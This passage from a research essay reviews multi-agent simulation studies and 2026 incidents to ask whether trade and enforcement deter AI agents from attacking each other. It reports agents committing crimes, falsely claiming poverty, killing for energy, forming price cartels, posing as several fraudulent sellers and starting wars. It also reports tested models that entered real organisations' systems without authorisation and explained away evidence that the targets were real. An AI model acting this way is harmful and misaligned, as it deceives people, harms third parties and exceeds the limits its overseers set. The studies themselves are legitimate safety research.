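Agents' behaviour also depended on which other agents shared their town. Crimes made up 4.6 percent of the Grok agents' actions in their own town but only 0.4 percent in the mixed town, where two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 crimes. The Claude town had no crime, but when Akkil and colleagues checked agents' statements against their accounts, they found 18 cases there in which an agent begged for credits while falsely claiming to have none, more than in any other town.

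Akkil and colleagues used each company's cheaper models and reported one typical run per town, though they say repeated runs had similar results. Their comparison suggests that the choice of model can matter more than the text of the rules. It can't show the effect of enforcement, because every town had the same means of enforcement.

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no way to find more. Either agent could share its energy, or kill the other and take what it had. Even standing still used one unit per step, so killing the other agent gained the killer at most 20 more steps. GPT-4o attacked in 83 percent of trials and two Gemini models in 50 percent, while the other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 percent of trials.

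These agents had no law, no market and almost no future, so trade theory would not predict peace among them. The differences between models are more surprising, but they may not be reliable. All the percentages are multiples of one-sixth, so each probably comes from only six trials. And when Masumori and Ikegami added a sentence telling the agents they were players in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17 percent.

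### Cartels and fraud in simulated markets

Most market experiments leave out force, but agents can still break the rules. The survey *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) cites studies in which agents with competing profit goals quietly divided up a market instead of competing. One of these studies found that only strict enforcement curbed the collusion. Many of the markets had just two agents, which interacted in a fixed way.

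*Agent Bazaar* (2026) found the opposite problem, where agents sold goods below cost. But it also reports that leading models formed price cartels in Vending-Bench Arena, a contest between simulated businesses. Anthropic found that its model Claude Fable 5 justified fixing prices in a business test after calling the practice unethical.

If AI agents form cartels this easily, they may have less reason to fight one another, but people who buy from them could end up poorer because cartels raise prices.

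Fraud is a more direct threat to the peace. *Agent Bazaar* describes single agents that each posed as several sellers, with listings that looked different but were equally fraudulent. A boycott like the Maghribi traders' would not work against such an agent.

### War games without trade

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had agents choose in each round whether to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ended the game. The outcomes ranked in the same order as in Salib and Goldstein's first game between humans and AIs, so an agent did best by attacking one that did nothing.

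Chupilkin ran 80 games of each version, using GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini. In the basic version, two agents played without messages and did not know how long the game would last. The other versions each changed one feature. The last column of the table is calculated from Chupilkin's counts of how many agents attacked in each war.

| Version | Games that ended in war | Agents that attacked |
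|---|---|---|
| Basic | 65% | 49% |
| Three agents | 81% | 62% |
| Agents know there are ten rounds | 100% | 83% |
| Agents can send public messages | 42.5% | 26% |

Each agent attacked more often when a third was added. War would have become more likely even without this change, because one more agent could start it. The increase in attacks per agent counts against the idea that larger numbers make agents peaceful, though three is still a small number. The result for a known ending fits the worry Salib discussed with Filan about a war whose date both sides can foresee.

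Agents attacked less when they could send messages, even though the messages weren't binding. In one game, a GPT-5 agent proposed that anyone who wanted to attack should announce it a round ahead. But GPT-5 was the most warlike model, with 96 percent of its games ending in war. Claude Sonnet never attacked in the basic version, with or without messages, yet all its games ended in war when the agents knew how many rounds there would be.

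In the basic version, 51 of the 52 wars began in the first round, before the agents had any experience of each other, so reputation could not have restrained the attackers. The games put agents in the situation where trade is supposed to help, but they don't test whether it does, because the agents had no trade to lose. Chupilkin suggests studying economic interdependence in later experiments.

### When models entered real systems

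In 2026 several developers disclosed that their models had entered outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI reported that some of its own models had reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Anthropic found four incidents, each with a different Claude model. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had given them access. Anthropic at first thought the incidents were mostly failures of procedure, but after a closer investigation it concluded in September 2026 that the models had also behaved badly. They had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and had been willing to risk harm to finish a task. Anthropic found no sign that the models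 had goals beyond the task, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they had done.

The models treated boundaries differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. When Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with clues that nobody had given permission, the model went ahead much less often. When replays made it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged more often that it might do real harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. In a simulated version of its incident, it took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

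The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident in July 2026. Here the testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, had switched off some safety filters. Agents acted without permission against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI findings quoted by Cyber Daily. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol took the other two. The attempts failed and, as far as AISI knows, harmed nobody, according to the technical report quoted by Willison (2026).

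These models were carrying out tasks that people had given them, and had no customers or savings of their own to weigh against the gains from an attack. The incidents are therefore no evidence against the idea that trade deters attacks, but they do count against assuming that agents will respect other people's property when nothing forces them to. More capable models may not be any better. In its tests for cheating, AISI found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it tried to break the rules, and it suspects that training matters more.

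### Testing trade, property and enforcement separately

Dai and colleagues, Akkil and colleagues and Chupilkin all let agents attack one another, but none of them switched trade, secure property and enforcement on and off separately. An experiment could do this with eight kinds of world. In every world, agents would produce different goods, and any agent could pay to shut another down for good and seize what it held. The worlds would differ in three ways:

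- **Trade:** agents either can or can't exchange goods.
- **Secure property:** software either locks nine-tenths of each agent's goods so that no attacker can take them, or locks nothing.
- **Enforcement:** a judge either makes attackers pay damages or does not exist.

*Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (2025) used the same approach for a different question, varying threats to a group's resources independently of threats to its identity and values. The trading part would not need much new software either, because *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) provides an open-source market in which agents can find one another, negotiate and pay.

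Trade also makes agents richer, which might change how they behave even if they didn't fear losing customers. So the researchers should give agents in the worlds without trade enough extra goods to make up the difference. They should count each world as one observation, since agents in the same world influence each other. Suppose trade cut the share of worlds with a war from 65 to 42.5 percent, as messages did in Chupilkin's game. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 percent significance level, the researchers would need about 150 worlds, or 19 of each kind. Testing whether trade reduces war only when there is also a judge could take four times as many.

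The results could still reflect human writing more than incentives. Masumori and Ikegami think their agents learned to value survival from the human text in their training data, and agents could have learned to share food or take revenge in the same way. Using invented goods and avoiding words like "steal" would make it harder for agents to copy a familiar story. The researchers could also tell the agents in some worlds that it is all a game. If that changed the results more than the judge did, the experiment would measure little about law.

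Simulated losses may also not influence an agent's behavior. In Anthropic's replays, the newer Claude models took harmful actions only after stating that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic is unsure how they would behave in a real system. Researchers could make the stakes a little more real by letting agents keep the computing time they earn and use it for later work.

Most runs have been too short to show slow changes in power, which are central to Fearon's theory. Experiments should therefore include some worlds where a few agents grow much faster than the rest over several months. They should also include worlds where the judge disappears halfway through, since *PAVE* found no earlier study that tested what agents do after enforcement stops. If the agents kept respecting property, they would resemble the villagers in Benin more than Duffy and Kim's students.

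A final version could test whether humans would share in the peace. A few agents would own half the goods but produce nothing, like the idle human owners in Assadi's argument. If the productive agents left these owners alone even without a judge, and any robbery of the owners made the other agents work less and arm more, the result would support Assadi's argument. If the productive agents robbed the owners and then kept trading with one another as before, the result would support Yudkowsky and Soares.
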